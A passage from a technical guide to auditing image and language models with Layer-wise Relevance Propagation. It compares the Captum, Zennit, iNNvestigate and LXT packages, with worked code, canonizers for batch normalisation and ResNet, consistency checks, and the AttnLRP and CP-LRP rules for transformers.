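            layer.rule = GammaRule()
    maps = LRP(model).attribute(images, target=labels)
```

This code applies the gamma rule to all two-dimensional convolutional layers, including the first, and leaves the other layers on the epsilon rule. A user can check whether version 0.9.0 still deletes rules by assigning them once, running the same batch twice and comparing the maps.

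The documentation and the code also differ on scale. According to the documentation, the relevances of an image add up to 1, and users should multiply them by the class score to make them comparable with other implementations. But the December 2025 code already multiplies by the class score before returning the map. For a class score of 20, a user who follows the documentation would get a map that adds up to 400. If the score is negative, the second multiplication also reverses every sign. Captum can return the convergence delta, which is the difference between the class score and the total relevance. It should be close to zero if the scale is right and little relevance has gone to biases or ε.

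According to the GitHub report, Captum's alpha-beta rule for α = 1 and β = 0 drops negative weights instead of negative contributions. This matters in the first layer, where normalised pixel values can be negative, but not after a ReLU, where activations are never negative and a contribution has the same sign as its weight. For a neuron with inputs 2, −1 and −1, weights 1, −2 and 1, and a relevance of 1, the contributions are 2, 2 and −1, so the inputs should receive relevances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Dropping the negative weight gives them 2, 0 and −1 instead. The second input wrongly receives no relevance, and the third receives negative relevance, which the rule should never produce.

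Zennit had a similar problem with its z-plus rule for negative inputs, which was fixed in version 0.4.5 according to Zennit's *Releases*. An auditor using either package can catch such mistakes by working through one small neuron by hand and comparing the result with the package's output.

### What an unmaintained package costs

LRP packages depend closely on the framework they are built on. Zennit, for instance, replaces the gradients that PyTorch passes backward, so a change in how PyTorch handles gradients can break it. This happened with PyTorch 1.10, and Safety's *Zennit* lists the fix in version 0.4.3. iNNvestigate likewise has separate releases to support TensorFlow 2.13 and 2.14. Without such updates, the auditor has to keep an old version of the framework installed, often with an old version of Python, and may be unable to load newer models.

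New network designs are another problem, because someone has to decide how relevance should pass through each new type of layer. Captum's December 2025 code has default rules for two-dimensional convolutions, dense layers, batch normalisation, several pooling layers and a special module for additions. It also handles ReLU, dropout and tanh. Any other layer type, including the one-dimensional convolutions common in time series models, raises an error unless the user supplies a rule. The error is inconvenient but safer than a plausible map based on the wrong rule. Since version 0.6.0, Captum's LRP also raises an error when it detects that a model reuses a module, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*.

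Maintenance helps less with reproducibility, because corrections can change the maps. In version 0.4.5, Zennit's developers also set the bias to zero in the flat rule, so a composite that uses this rule may give different results before and after the update. Defaults also differ between packages. The Julia package sets ε to 0.000001 by default, a ten-thousandth of the typical value in the 2026 paper. Zennit's default alpha-beta setting is α = 2, β = 1, so the β = −1 recommended in the 2026 paper is incompatible with its code. An auditor should therefore save the exact versions of the package and the framework, and all the rule parameters.

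Users who have to replace an old package can test the new one against the old one's output. Ecosyste.ms' *test-data-innvestigate* describes a collection of results from iNNvestigate 1.0.9, intended for testing later versions and other LRP implementations. An auditor can make a smaller test set by saving the model's scores and maps for a few dozen images before switching. If the new software reproduces the scores but not the maps, the rules or their parameters probably differ.

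### Which package to use

For a standard convolutional network in PyTorch, Zennit is the best choice. It includes a ready-to-use EpsilonGammaBox, and its canonizers cover the common VGG and ResNet networks. Its main requirement is that every operation, including each activation function, be a PyTorch module, as Zennit's *Getting started* explains. A model that calls ReLU as a plain function needs a small rewrite first. Captum is a reasonable alternative if a project already uses it and the auditor is willing to assign and check the rules.

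iNNvestigate can explain an old Keras model without converting it to another framework. It should run in a separate environment with TensorFlow 2.14 or whichever earlier supported version the model needs. The instructions on the iNNvestigate page include disabling eager execution, TensorFlow's default mode of running each operation immediately. Because this setting affects the whole program, it is easiest to compute the maps in a separate script and save them to files. CoRelAy can cluster maps from any package, so the auditor can still carry out the later steps of the audit. If the auditor needs a composite that iNNvestigate does not provide, moving the weights to PyTorch and using Zennit may be less work than extending iNNvestigate. According to Anders and colleagues, iNNvestigate's design makes custom rules difficult. Maps from the converted model are meaningful only if it gives the same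 scores as the original.

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image classifiers, need rules for attention and layer normalisation. Captum has no default rule for layer normalisation, and the usual Zennit composites were designed for convolutional networks, so specialised packages such as LXT and DynamicLRP are a better starting point. tdhook, a newer PyTorch package, combines rules adapted from Zennit and LXT.

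Captum is the most convenient package for a quick baseline, but on a ReLU network its default LRP setting adds little to gradient times input, which Captum also provides and which doesn't need a rule for each layer. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one, is a more informative second method. Captum includes it, along with occlusion. If a comparison reports poor results for "LRP" computed with Captum's defaults, it tested the uniform epsilon rule, and its results are little evidence about composites.

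## Computing relevance maps with Zennit

Zennit keeps PyTorch's backward pass but replaces the calculation at each layer, so that each pixel receives a relevance instead of a gradient. An auditor can therefore explain most convolutional networks with a few lines of code, without retraining them.

### How Zennit replaces the gradient

A PyTorch layer is usually a module, an object that holds the layer's weights and computes its output. In the forward pass, from image to score, PyTorch records every operation in a graph, and in the backward pass it works through the graph in reverse. Modules also have hooks, to which other code can attach functions for PyTorch to call before or after the module runs. According to Anders and colleagues, Zennit uses them as follows:

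1. Just before a layer runs, a pre-forward hook inserts an identity node into the graph, which passes the layer's input on unchanged. Zennit attaches a backward hook to this node.
2. When the layer has run, a forward hook attaches a second backward hook to its output.
3. In the backward pass, relevance arrives at the output in place of a gradient, and the second hook stores it.
4. PyTorch continues to the identity node. The hook there retrieves the stored relevance, applies the propagation rule and overwrites the layer's ordinary gradient with the result.

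The layer below receives the overwritten values as its incoming relevance, and the process repeats down to the pixels. Two layers sometimes take the same activations as input. Each layer has its own identity node, so its rule overwrites only the relevance that passes through that layer, and PyTorch then adds the two results.

Most rules differ only in the weights and inputs that they use. Zennit can therefore compute them with one formula:

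Rᵢ = aᵢ × Σⱼ (∂z̃ⱼ/∂aᵢ) × Rⱼ / z̃ⱼ

Here z̃ⱼ is the sum of neuron j, recalculated with the rule's modified weights. Everything after aᵢ is a gradient computation that starts from Rⱼ / z̃ⱼ, so PyTorch can compute it with its fast code for dense and convolutional layers. For the earlier example neuron, with activations 2, 1 and 1 and weights 1, 1 and −2, the gamma rule with γ = 1 gives modified weights of 2, 2 and −2, and z̃ is 4. For a relevance of 1, the modified gradient is 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying it by the activations gives 1, 0.5 and −0.5, the same shares as before. The box rule combines three terms of this kind, and the flat rule treats all inputs and weights as constant.

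Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* explains that a layer without a rule keeps its ordinary gradient. This is correct for max pooling, which outputs the largest value in each small patch, because its gradient sends all the relevance back to that value. Concatenation, cropping and constant padding also need no rule. For activation functions, Zennit's LRP composites use a rule called Pass, which sends relevance through unchanged. Without it, a sigmoid with an input of 4 would multiply the relevance by its slope, about 0.018, and nearly all of it would be lost. Average pooling and explicit sums use the Norm rule, which divides relevance among the terms in proportion to their share of the total.

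### The VGG-16 example

The 2023 preprint by Anders and colleagues includes a short program for VGG-16 with batch normalisation. It uses random numbers as the image and random weights, so its map has no meaning. The version below keeps its main steps but loads a trained model and a photograph, and saves a heatmap:

```python
import torch
from PIL import Image
from torchvision.models import vgg16_bn, VGG16_BN_Weights
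from zennit.attribution import Gradient
from zennit.canonizers import SequentialMergeBatchNorm
from zennit.composites import EpsilonGammaBox
from zennit.image import imgify

weights = VGG16_BN_Weights.IMAGENET1K_V1
model = vgg16_bn(weights=weights).eval()
photo = Image.open('horse.jpg').convert('RGB')
image = weights.transforms()(photo)[None]

merge = SequentialMergeBatchNorm()
composite = EpsilonGammaBox(low=-3., high=3., canonizers=[merge])

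label = 339  # "sorrel", a type of horse
start = torch.eye(1000)[[label]]

with Gradient(model=model, composite=composite) as attributor:
    scores, relevance = attributor(image, start)

relevance = relevance.detach() * scores[0, label].item()
pixels = relevance.sum(1)[0].numpy()
imgify(pixels, symmetric=True, cmap='coldnhot').save('map.png')
```

The published program omits the call to `eval()`, which is necessary here. It makes batch normalisation use the averages stored during training instead of those of the current batch, and switches off dropout, which randomly sets neuron outputs to zero during training. `transforms()` resizes, crops and normalises the photograph as the model requires, and `[None]` turns the single image into a batch of one.

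`SequentialMergeBatchNorm` is a canonizer that merges each batch normalisation layer into the convolution before it. The composite applies the canonizer before attaching the rules.

`EpsilonGammaBox` gives each layer the first matching rule from an ordered list of pairs, each made up of a layer type and a rule. A separate list covers the first layer. An auditor can change the composite by adding new pairs to the front of either list. For example, passing `first_map=[(Convolution, Flat())]` replaces the box rule with the flat rule, although Zennit still requires the pixel bounds. `NameMapComposite` assigns rules by layer name, which is more transparent for an audit of a single model.

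The auditor should also set ε explicitly. Zennit's documentation uses 0.000001 in its example composite, which makes the epsilon rule practically the same as LRP-0. The `Stabilizer` class has a `norm_scale` option that scales ε by the typical size of a layer's sums, so one setting has a similar effect in different networks.

The box rule needs `low` and `high`, the lowest and highest values a pixel can have after normalisation. The published values, −3 and 3, are safe but wider than necessary. With the standard ImageNet normalisation, the limits are about −2.12 and 2.25 for red, −2.04 and 2.43 for green, and −1.80 and 2.64 for blue. Under these limits, a black pixel contributes nothing through a positive weight w in the red channel, because it is at its minimum. With a lower bound of −3 it contributes 0.88w, so dark background can receive relevance. Bounds that are too narrow do more harm,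 and this mistake is easy to make by passing 0 and 1, the range of the image before normalisation. If the three inputs of the example neuron had limits of 1.5 and 2, the shares would be 0.25, −0.25 and 1, and the second input would wrongly count as opposing the neuron.

The flat rule avoids the problem because it ignores pixel values. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) use it in the first layer and note that this makes the map independent of how the input was normalised.

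`Gradient` is an attributor, Zennit's name for an object that runs the forward and backward passes an attribution method needs. Inside the `with` block, the model has the canonizer's changes and the hooks, and Zennit removes both afterwards. Saving the model's weights inside this block would store the merged version instead of the original. Other attributors implement integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. Combining SmoothGrad with a composite gives a smoothed version of LRP. A composite has no effect on occlusion, which doesn't use gradients.

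`start` contains the relevance at the output. It is row 339 of the identity matrix `torch.eye(1000)`, so the backward pass begins with a relevance of 1 for "sorrel" and 0 for every other class. All relevance in earlier layers is proportional to this starting value, so multiplying the map by the class score afterwards gives the same result as starting from the score. The multiplication also corrects the signs when the score is negative. Suppose an output neuron has contributions of 1 and −3, which add up to −2. Starting from a relevance of 1, LRP-0 returns −0.5 and 1.5, as if the second input had supported the class. Multiplying by −2 gives 1 and −3.

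### The true class or the predicted class

Computing a relevance map for the true class instead of the predicted class makes a difference only when the model misclassifies the image. If it labels a horse as a cow, the "cow" map shows what led to the mistake, and the "horse" map shows which parts of the image supported "horse" and which counted against it.

To investigate errors, an auditor should therefore begin with the predicted class. For clustering, the true class is usually the better choice, because the clusters are meant to show the strategies that a model uses for one class. If the maps of a few horse images explained the output "cow" instead, they could form a separate cluster for that reason alone. However, when the true class has a low or negative score, there is little support to divide, and the map may consist mostly of large positive and negative amounts that cancel. Storing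 the predictions with the maps allows the auditor to leave out misclassified images or examine them separately. The files that ViRelAy reads can hold the true labels and the class scores, and its project file records whether the maps explain the true or the predicted class.

An auditor may also want to know why the model preferred "horse" to "cow". Scaling each map by its class score and then subtracting the "cow" map from the "horse" map explains the difference between the scores. Evidence that supports both classes equally cancels, leaving the evidence that favors one over the other.

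### Colours and scaling

The program adds up the relevance of each pixel's three colour channels and converts the sums to colours. In the `coldnhot` colour map, zero is black, positive relevance runs from red to yellow, and negative relevance is blue. `symmetric=True` places zero in the middle of the scale. Without this setting, the scale runs from the lowest to the highest value in the map. If those values are −1 and 9, zero is a tenth of the way up the scale, and irrelevant pixels appear in a colour meant for negative relevance.

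Even a symmetric scale can hide an artefact. Suppose one pixel on a horse's eye has a relevance of 100 and a watermark covers 400 pixels with a relevance of 2 each. The watermark has eight times the total relevance of the eye pixel, but its pixels reach only 2 per cent of full intensity and look black. Setting the ends of the scale at the 99th percentile of the absolute values makes such regions visible. When images are compared, their maps should all use the same scale, because otherwise a weak map will look as strong as any other.

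Some colour maps hide weak relevance by design. Anders and colleagues demonstrate Zennit's short notation for custom colours with a map in green, light grey and magenta. On a symmetric scale, this map gives the same grey to all relevance with a magnitude below about an eighth of the maximum. This makes a clear figure for a paper but would be a poor choice for finding small watermarks.

Zennit saves heatmaps with 256 intensity levels and a separate colour palette, so users can change the colours later without recomputing the relevance. They cannot recover differences smaller than one level, which on a symmetric scale is about 0.8 per cent of the maximum. Auditors should therefore save the relevance values themselves and use those for clustering. They should also be careful with heatmaps from versions before 0.4.4, because the release notes for that version list a fix for the seismic colour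 map, whose colours were reversed.

### Why equivalent networks can get different maps

An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives the same map for functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks that give the same output for every input. Gradients have this property because they depend only on the function the network computes, but LRP does not, because its rules also depend on how the network divides the computation into layers.

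Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Its first layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 3 and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ = 1, and its output is h₁ − h₂ = 2. The layers have no activation function between them, so they could be merged into one that outputs 2x₂, which doesn't depend on x₁.

In the merged network, the z-plus rule gives all of the relevance to x₂. In the original network, it ignores h₂, which has a negative weight, and gives all of the relevance to h₁, which passes two thirds to x₁ and one third to x₂. The rule therefore gives x₁ the most relevance, although x₁ has no effect on the output. LRP-0 doesn't have this problem in either network because it follows the gradient, so the 2 that x₁ gets from h₁ and the −2 it gets from h₂ cancel.

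Canonizers temporarily rewrite the network into one standard form without changing its output. The auditor still has to accept that form as the right one. Merging is a sensible standard in this example because the separation into h₁ and h₂ does not affect what the network computes.

#### Merging batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is the most common reason to merge layers. It stabilises training by subtracting a mean from each value, dividing by a standard deviation, multiplying by a learned scale and adding a learned shift. Once training is over, all four numbers are constant, so the operation is linear and fits into the layer before it:

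new weight = weight × scale / standard deviation

new bias = (bias − mean) × scale / standard deviation + shift

Suppose that a neuron has a weight of 2 and a bias of 1, followed by a normalisation with mean 3, standard deviation 2, scale 4 and shift 1. The new weight is 2 × 4 / 2 = 4, and the new bias is (1 − 3) × 4 / 2 + 1 = −3. For an input of 3, the original layers compute 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and then (7 − 3) / 2 × 4 + 1 = 9. The merged layer computes 4 × 3 − 3 = 9. (PyTorch also adds a tiny constant to the variance before taking the square root, which doesn't matter here.)

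With a relevance of 9 at the output and LRP-0 in the first layer, the input's relevance depends on what happens to the normalisation:

| Treatment of the normalisation | Relevance passed to the first layer | Relevance of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Merged into the first layer | – | 12 |
| Separate linear layer with LRP-0 | 14 | 12 |
| Ignored, using the Pass rule | 9 | 7.7 |
| No rule, so ordinary gradient | 18 | 15.4 |

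The input's relevance can exceed 9 because the biases receive the rest, which is −3 in the merged layer. The last row shows Zennit's result when the user forgets the canonizer. The relevance doubles at this layer because the ratio of scale to standard deviation is 2, and a similar error occurs at each of the thirteen normalisations in VGG-16. Since this ratio differs between channels, the error also changes the pattern of the map.

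*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) merges the layers in its experiments, but mentions that the normalisation could instead be kept as a separate linear layer, in the form of a 1 × 1 convolution. Both approaches give the same result for LRP-0, as the table shows, but they may differ for other rules. For example, the gamma rule would amplify positive weights twice if the normalisation stayed separate, and once if it were merged.

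`SequentialMergeBatchNorm` finds layers to merge by listing the model's modules in the order the programmer defined them and looking for a normalisation next to a dense or convolutional layer. The layers may run in a different order. If the program defines two convolutions and then their two normalisations, the canonizer could merge the second convolution with the first one's normalisation. For such models, `NamedMergeBatchNorm` lets the user name the pairs. A correct merge leaves the class scores the same apart from rounding, so comparing the scores with and without the composite reveals a wrong merge.

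Padding also complicates merging when the normalisation comes before the convolution. The normalisation above turns an input x into 2x − 5. A convolution usually pads its input with zeros so that the filter fits at the borders, and here it adds them after the normalisation. A merged layer would add the zeros to the original input, where a zero corresponds to a normalised value of −5, so the outputs along the border would change. To keep them the same, the merged layer has to pad with 2.5, because 2 × 2.5 − 5 = 0.

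#### The residual sum in ResNet

A ResNet consists of blocks, each of which adds its input to the output of a few convolutional layers. The path that carries the input directly to the sum is called a skip connection. PyTorch code often writes the addition as a plus sign, so there is no module to which Zennit could attach a rule. The ordinary gradient of a sum passes the full incoming value to both terms. An incoming relevance of 4 would become 4 on the skip connection and 4 on the convolutional path, doubling the total in each block. ResNet-50 has sixteen blocks, so the total could grow by a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

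`ResNetCanonizer` replaces the plus sign with a module called `Sum` and merges the batch normalisations. The composite then applies the Norm rule to the sum. If the skip connection carries a value of 3 and the convolutional path a value of 1, a relevance of 4 is divided into 3 and 1. If the values have opposite signs, such as 3 and −2, a relevance of 1 is divided into 3 and −2. LRP-0 produces the same build-up of cancelling amounts within a layer.

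Canonizers are specific to a model's code. Zennit's canonizers cover the ResNets in Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, but a ResNet written by someone else may need a new one. Zennit 0.4.0 added support for the blocks used in the smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) uses the same technique for DeepLabV3+, which labels each pixel of an image, and for the object detectors YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. All three models add parallel paths together inside their blocks.

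### Evidence that canonizers improve the maps

Canonization leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so its effect on the maps is easy to test. Researchers can explain the same predictions with and without it, and any difference in the maps must come from the attribution method. But a difference is not necessarily an improvement, so researchers also need a separate measure of quality.

The early arguments were mostly theoretical. In *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020) note that some earlier work bypassed normalisation layers, as in the "ignored" row above, and show how to merge them instead. None of them worked on the original LRP paper, so their work gives some independent support for merging in convolutional networks. They reserve judgement on dense layers, because LRP seemed to them incompatible with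 batch normalisation there. VGG-16 has no normalisation in its dense layers, but an auditor should test the maps with particular care if a network has it there.

Anders and colleagues cite two studies for their claim that canonization measurably improves attributions. Motzkus, Weber and Lapuschkin (2022), in *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization*, tested VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with batch normalisation and found a benefit. They describe earlier evidence as purely qualitative, so for several years people merged batch normalisation layers because the method was mathematically simple and the resulting heatmaps looked better.

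In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023) developed canonizers for VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet, as well as for Relation Networks, which answer questions about images. They compared several attribution methods with and without canonization on PASCAL VOC, the 2017 ImageNet benchmark and CLEVR-XAI, which pairs computer-generated scenes with questions and identifies the objects relevant to each answer. Canonization generally helped, with some exceptions for EfficientNet and DenseNet.

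DenseNet is difficult to canonize because each layer normalises the combined outputs of many earlier layers and applies a ReLU before the next convolution. The ReLU prevents merging the normalisation into that convolution. Merging it into the earlier convolutions is not straightforward either, because each of them feeds several normalisations with different constants. A canonizer for DenseNet therefore has to rearrange much more of the network than one for VGG.

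Lapuschkin co-wrote both studies, and Samek and Binder co-wrote the second, so the quantitative evidence comes from LRP's developers. For VGG and ResNet, an auditor can rely on the calculations above without this evidence. For other architectures, the case for the canonizer depends more on measurements, so computing the maps with and without it and testing both is worthwhile.

### Checking the total relevance in each layer

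Most mistakes in a Zennit setup don't raise an error. They still produce a plausible heatmap, but many of them change the total relevance at a particular layer. The following code records the total at the input of every dense and convolutional layer:

```python
totals = []

def watch(module, inputs):
    name = type(module).__name__
    inputs[0].register_hook(
        lambda r: totals.append((name, r.sum().item())))

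kinds = (torch.nn.Conv2d, torch.nn.Linear)
handles = [m.register_forward_pre_hook(watch)
           for m in model.modules() if isinstance(m, kinds)]

check = EpsilonGammaBox(low=-3., high=3., canonizers=[merge],
                        zero_params='bias')
with Gradient(model=model, composite=check) as attributor:
    attributor(image, start)

for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()
for name, total in totals:
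    print(name, round(total, 3))
```

The list runs from the last layer to the first. The setting `zero_params='bias'` leaves the biases out of the divisors, so they no longer absorb relevance. Since the backward pass starts from 1 and ε is tiny by default, all sixteen totals for VGG-16 should be close to 1. If one total differs clearly from the one before it, the fault lies between those two layers. Leaving out the biases is better for this check than for the final map. A neuron that is active mainly because of its bias may have contributions that almost cancel, so without the bias the divisor can be very small and the shares extreme.

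With the composite that produces the actual map, some changes in the total are legitimate:

| Rule | What can happen to the total |
|---|---|
| Flat, w-squared, box, Norm, Pass | It stays the same |
| LRP-0, gamma | It rises or falls by the share of the biases |
| Epsilon | It also loses relevance, especially where ε is large compared with a neuron's sum |
| z-plus | Neurons without positive contributions lose their relevance, and positive biases can take a share |
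| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | It doubles at neurons without negative contributions, and biases can take a share |

The alpha-beta entry follows from the formula, which always assigns the positive contributions α times the relevance, with α = 2 here. The negative contributions normally bring the total back to 1, but without them it stays at 2. In a ResNet, a layer inside a block receives only the relevance on its own path, so the totals should be compared where the blocks begin and end.

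The most common faults have fairly distinctive symptoms:

| Fault | Symptom | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| An addition outside a module | The total doubles at each sum | Use a canonizer that inserts a Sum module |
| An activation function outside a module | Relevance shrinks or changes sign at that point | Call the function as a module |
| A dense or convolutional module that runs twice | The total jumps at one of its uses | Create a separate module for each use, with the same weights |
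| An unmerged batch normalisation | The total changes at each normalisation | Add the canonizer |
| A wrong merge, or a model in training mode | The class scores change when the composite is active | Name the pairs explicitly, or call `eval()` |
| Pixel bounds that don't match the normalisation | Some pixel values lie outside `low` and `high` | Calculate the bounds from the normalisation |
| A colour scale set by a few extreme pixels | The heatmap is almost entirely black | Limit the scale and inspect the saved values |

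Leaving a ReLU outside a module usually does little harm, because its slope is 1 for active neurons and inactive neurons rarely have any relevance to lose. Smooth functions such as the SiLU in EfficientNet need to be rewritten as modules, because their slopes vary with the input and can even be negative. Many models call a single ReLU module several times, which is harmless because the Pass rule needs only the incoming relevance. Reusing a dense or convolutional module is riskier, because its rule also needs the layer's input, and a second call can overwrite the input stored during the first.

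Comparing the smallest and largest values in the normalised images with `low` and `high` is the reliable way to check the pixel bounds. The box rule's shares add up to 1 whatever the bounds are, so wrong bounds can send relevance to the wrong pixels without changing the total. Negative relevance at a pixel doesn't prove the bounds are wrong either, since the gamma rule can pass negative relevance to the first layer.

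## Applying the method to transformers

The rules for convolutional networks divide relevance according to weights that stay fixed after training. Transformers need additional rules because they also contain attention layers, which compute new weights for every image.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, often of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It then multiplies each token's query by every token's key to get a score for each pair. Softmax turns a token's scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the sum of all the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

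### Why attention does not fit the standard rules

The final sum has the same form as a dense layer, except that both factors in each product depend on the image. Suppose an attention weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, so their product is 2. Gradient times input assigns 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the weight and 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the value, which doubles the relevance from 2 to 4. The same doubling occurs where queries multiply keys.

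Softmax is strongly non-linear, and its outputs are not zero when its inputs are zero. If 200 tokens all have a score of zero, each still gets a weight of 1/200. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a hidden bias, which absorbs part of the relevance.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation. An auditor can merge batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer, but not layer normalisation, because its mean and standard deviation change with every token. Doubling all the inputs also doubles the standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Gradient times input, summed over the inputs, measures the effect of scaling them all together, so the sum is almost zero and nearly all the relevance disappears.

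The usual solution for layer normalisation is to treat the standard deviation as a constant. For example, if a number is 4 after subtracting the mean and the standard deviation is 2, the output is 2. Because the divisor is fixed, all of the output's relevance passes to the 4. Researchers agree much less on how to handle the products and softmax.

### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed CP-LRP (conservative propagation) in 2022. It treats the attention weights as constants, which makes the final sum an ordinary linear layer. Let pⱼᵢ be the weight that token j gives to token i, vᵢ one number in token i's value, and oⱼ the matching number in token j's output, with relevance Rⱼ. Then

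R(vᵢ) = Σⱼ pⱼᵢvᵢ / oⱼ × Rⱼ, and R(pⱼᵢ) = 0

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the relevance of each product evenly between its factors:

R(vᵢ) = ½ × Σⱼ pⱼᵢvᵢ / oⱼ × Rⱼ

R(pⱼᵢ) = ½ × pⱼᵢvᵢ / oⱼ × Rⱼ, added up over all the numbers in the value

Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 is multiplied by a value of 4, and the product has a relevance of 2. CP-LRP assigns all of this relevance to the value, while AttnLRP assigns 1 to each factor.

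AttnLRP then has to send the attention weight's relevance through softmax. For one token with scores sᵢ and weights pᵢ, the rule is

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ × (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ × Σₖ R(pₖ))

Finally, it divides the relevance of each score evenly between the query and the key.

Suppose the example token attends to two tokens with weights of 0.5 each, and their values are 4 and 0. The first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none. If both scores are 3, the first score gets 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 and the second gets 3 × (0 − 0.5) = −1.5. These add up to 0, so the hidden bias has absorbed the relevance of 1 that entered softmax. If both scores were 0, the attention weights would still be 0.5 each, but neither score would get any relevance.

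CP-LRP avoids this problem, but it cannot explain why the model attended to a particular patch, because it assigns no relevance to queries and keys. AttnLRP does assign relevance to them, but it divides the class score less exactly.

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by removing parts of the input in two separate runs, one starting with the most relevant parts and the other with the least relevant, and measuring the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area is better. ViT-B-16 is a standard vision transformer, and LLaMA 2-7b is a language model.

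| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP does best in all three tests. On the vision transformer, it also uses the gamma rule in the linear layers, and switching CP-LRP from epsilon to gamma closes about 96 per cent of the gap between the two methods. For images, the rule for the linear layers therefore matters far more than the treatment of attention. The researchers, who include Samek and Lapuschkin, saw no noise in the language models, so they kept the epsilon rule there. AttnLRP's advantage on those models comes from its attention rules.

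It also helps to check which version of CP-LRP a comparison uses. Early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and not in the dense layers between them, as Arras and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

### Using LXT

LXT (LRP eXplains Transformers), the software that accompanies AttnLRP, has two variants. The explicit variant replaces individual operations with versions that propagate relevance. The efficient variant changes a few gradients so that ordinary gradient times input gives the LRP relevance scores. LXT's developers now maintain only the efficient variant.

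For a supported model, the user patches the module that defines it and then runs a normal backward pass. The following code does this for Torchvision's vision transformer, with `photo` and `label` as in the VGG-16 example:

```python
from torchvision.models import vision_transformer
from lxt.efficient import monkey_patch

monkey_patch(vision_transformer)
weights = vision_transformer.ViT_B_16_Weights.IMAGENET1K_V1
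model = vision_transformer.vit_b_16(weights=weights).eval()

image = weights.transforms()(photo)[None].requires_grad_()
model(image)[0, label].backward()
pixels = (image * image.grad).sum(1)[0].detach()
```

The backward pass starts from a gradient of 1, which corresponds to a relevance equal to the class score, so the map needs no further scaling. Skip connections need no canonizer. If the terms of a sum are 3 and 1 and the gradient at the sum is 1, both terms receive that gradient, and multiplying it by the activations gives relevances of 3 and 1.

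This code is only a starting point, because it does not set a gamma rule for the linear layers. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* warns that vision transformers produce very noisy heatmaps without specialised rules. To add the gamma rule in the efficient variant, a user can replace a layer's output z with

z̃ × constant(z / z̃)

Here z̃ is the output with the gamma rule's modified weights, and "constant" means that no gradient passes through the ratio. The forward pass still gives z, but the backward pass uses the modified weights. A standard Zennit rule cannot directly replace this formula, because the rule expects relevance in the backward pass, whereas LXT's efficient variant passes gradients.

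For language models, the user must also replace the integer ID of each word or part of a word with its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, because integer IDs have no useful gradient. Multiplying each embedding by its gradient and summing the products gives one relevance score for each word or part of a word.

If LXT does not support a model, the user has to edit the model's code or write a patch:

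| Operation | What ordinary gradient times input does | Change in LXT |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two activations, in attention or a gated layer | Doubles the relevance | Halve the gradient |
| Smooth activation function such as GELU | Rescales the relevance | Pass the relevance through unchanged |
| Layer normalisation | Loses nearly all the relevance | Stop the gradient through the standard deviation |
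| Softmax | Already gives the AttnLRP rule | None |

With access to the attention code, a user can choose between the two methods by changing a couple of lines:

```python
from lxt.efficient.rules import divide_gradient, stop_gradient

scores = query @ key.transpose(-1, -2) / query.shape[-1] ** 0.5

# AttnLRP
weights = divide_gradient(scores, 2).softmax(-1)
output = divide_gradient(weights @ value, 2)

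# CP-LRP
weights = stop_gradient(scores.softmax(-1))
output = weights @ value
```

Many models compute the whole attention step in a single fused function. For these models, the user gets AttnLRP by halving the gradients of the query, the key and the output.

LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* lists LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers as supported. It warns that attributions for Qwen 3 lean towards the first token, and recommends explaining GPT-2 by contrasting one output with another. The developers tested version 2.1 with PyTorch 2.6.0 and Hugging Face Transformers 4.52.4. Hugging Face often changes its model code, which can break a patch, so an auditor should keep to these versions where possible.

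LXT uses the 3-clause BSD licence, but its page describes LRP as a patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific use. The standard BSD text contains no such restriction. Since the claim is about LRP and not just LXT, a company should clarify its position before using LRP commercially with any package.

### The leave-one-out objection

Leave-one-out attribution is occlusion applied to one input at a time, such as a word or a pixel. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a reference for assessing AttnLRP and CP-LRP. None of the paper's researchers belongs to the groups that developed LRP.

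Their first objection is that an even split depends on how a program groups its multiplications. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, with a relevance of 24. If the program computes (2 × 3) × 4, the shares are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives 24 to every factor in both cases, because setting any factor to zero makes the product zero. AttnLRP's even-split rule also covers products of three factors, so treating the multiplication as a single operation would give 8 to each, but it is difficult to decide which operations to group together.

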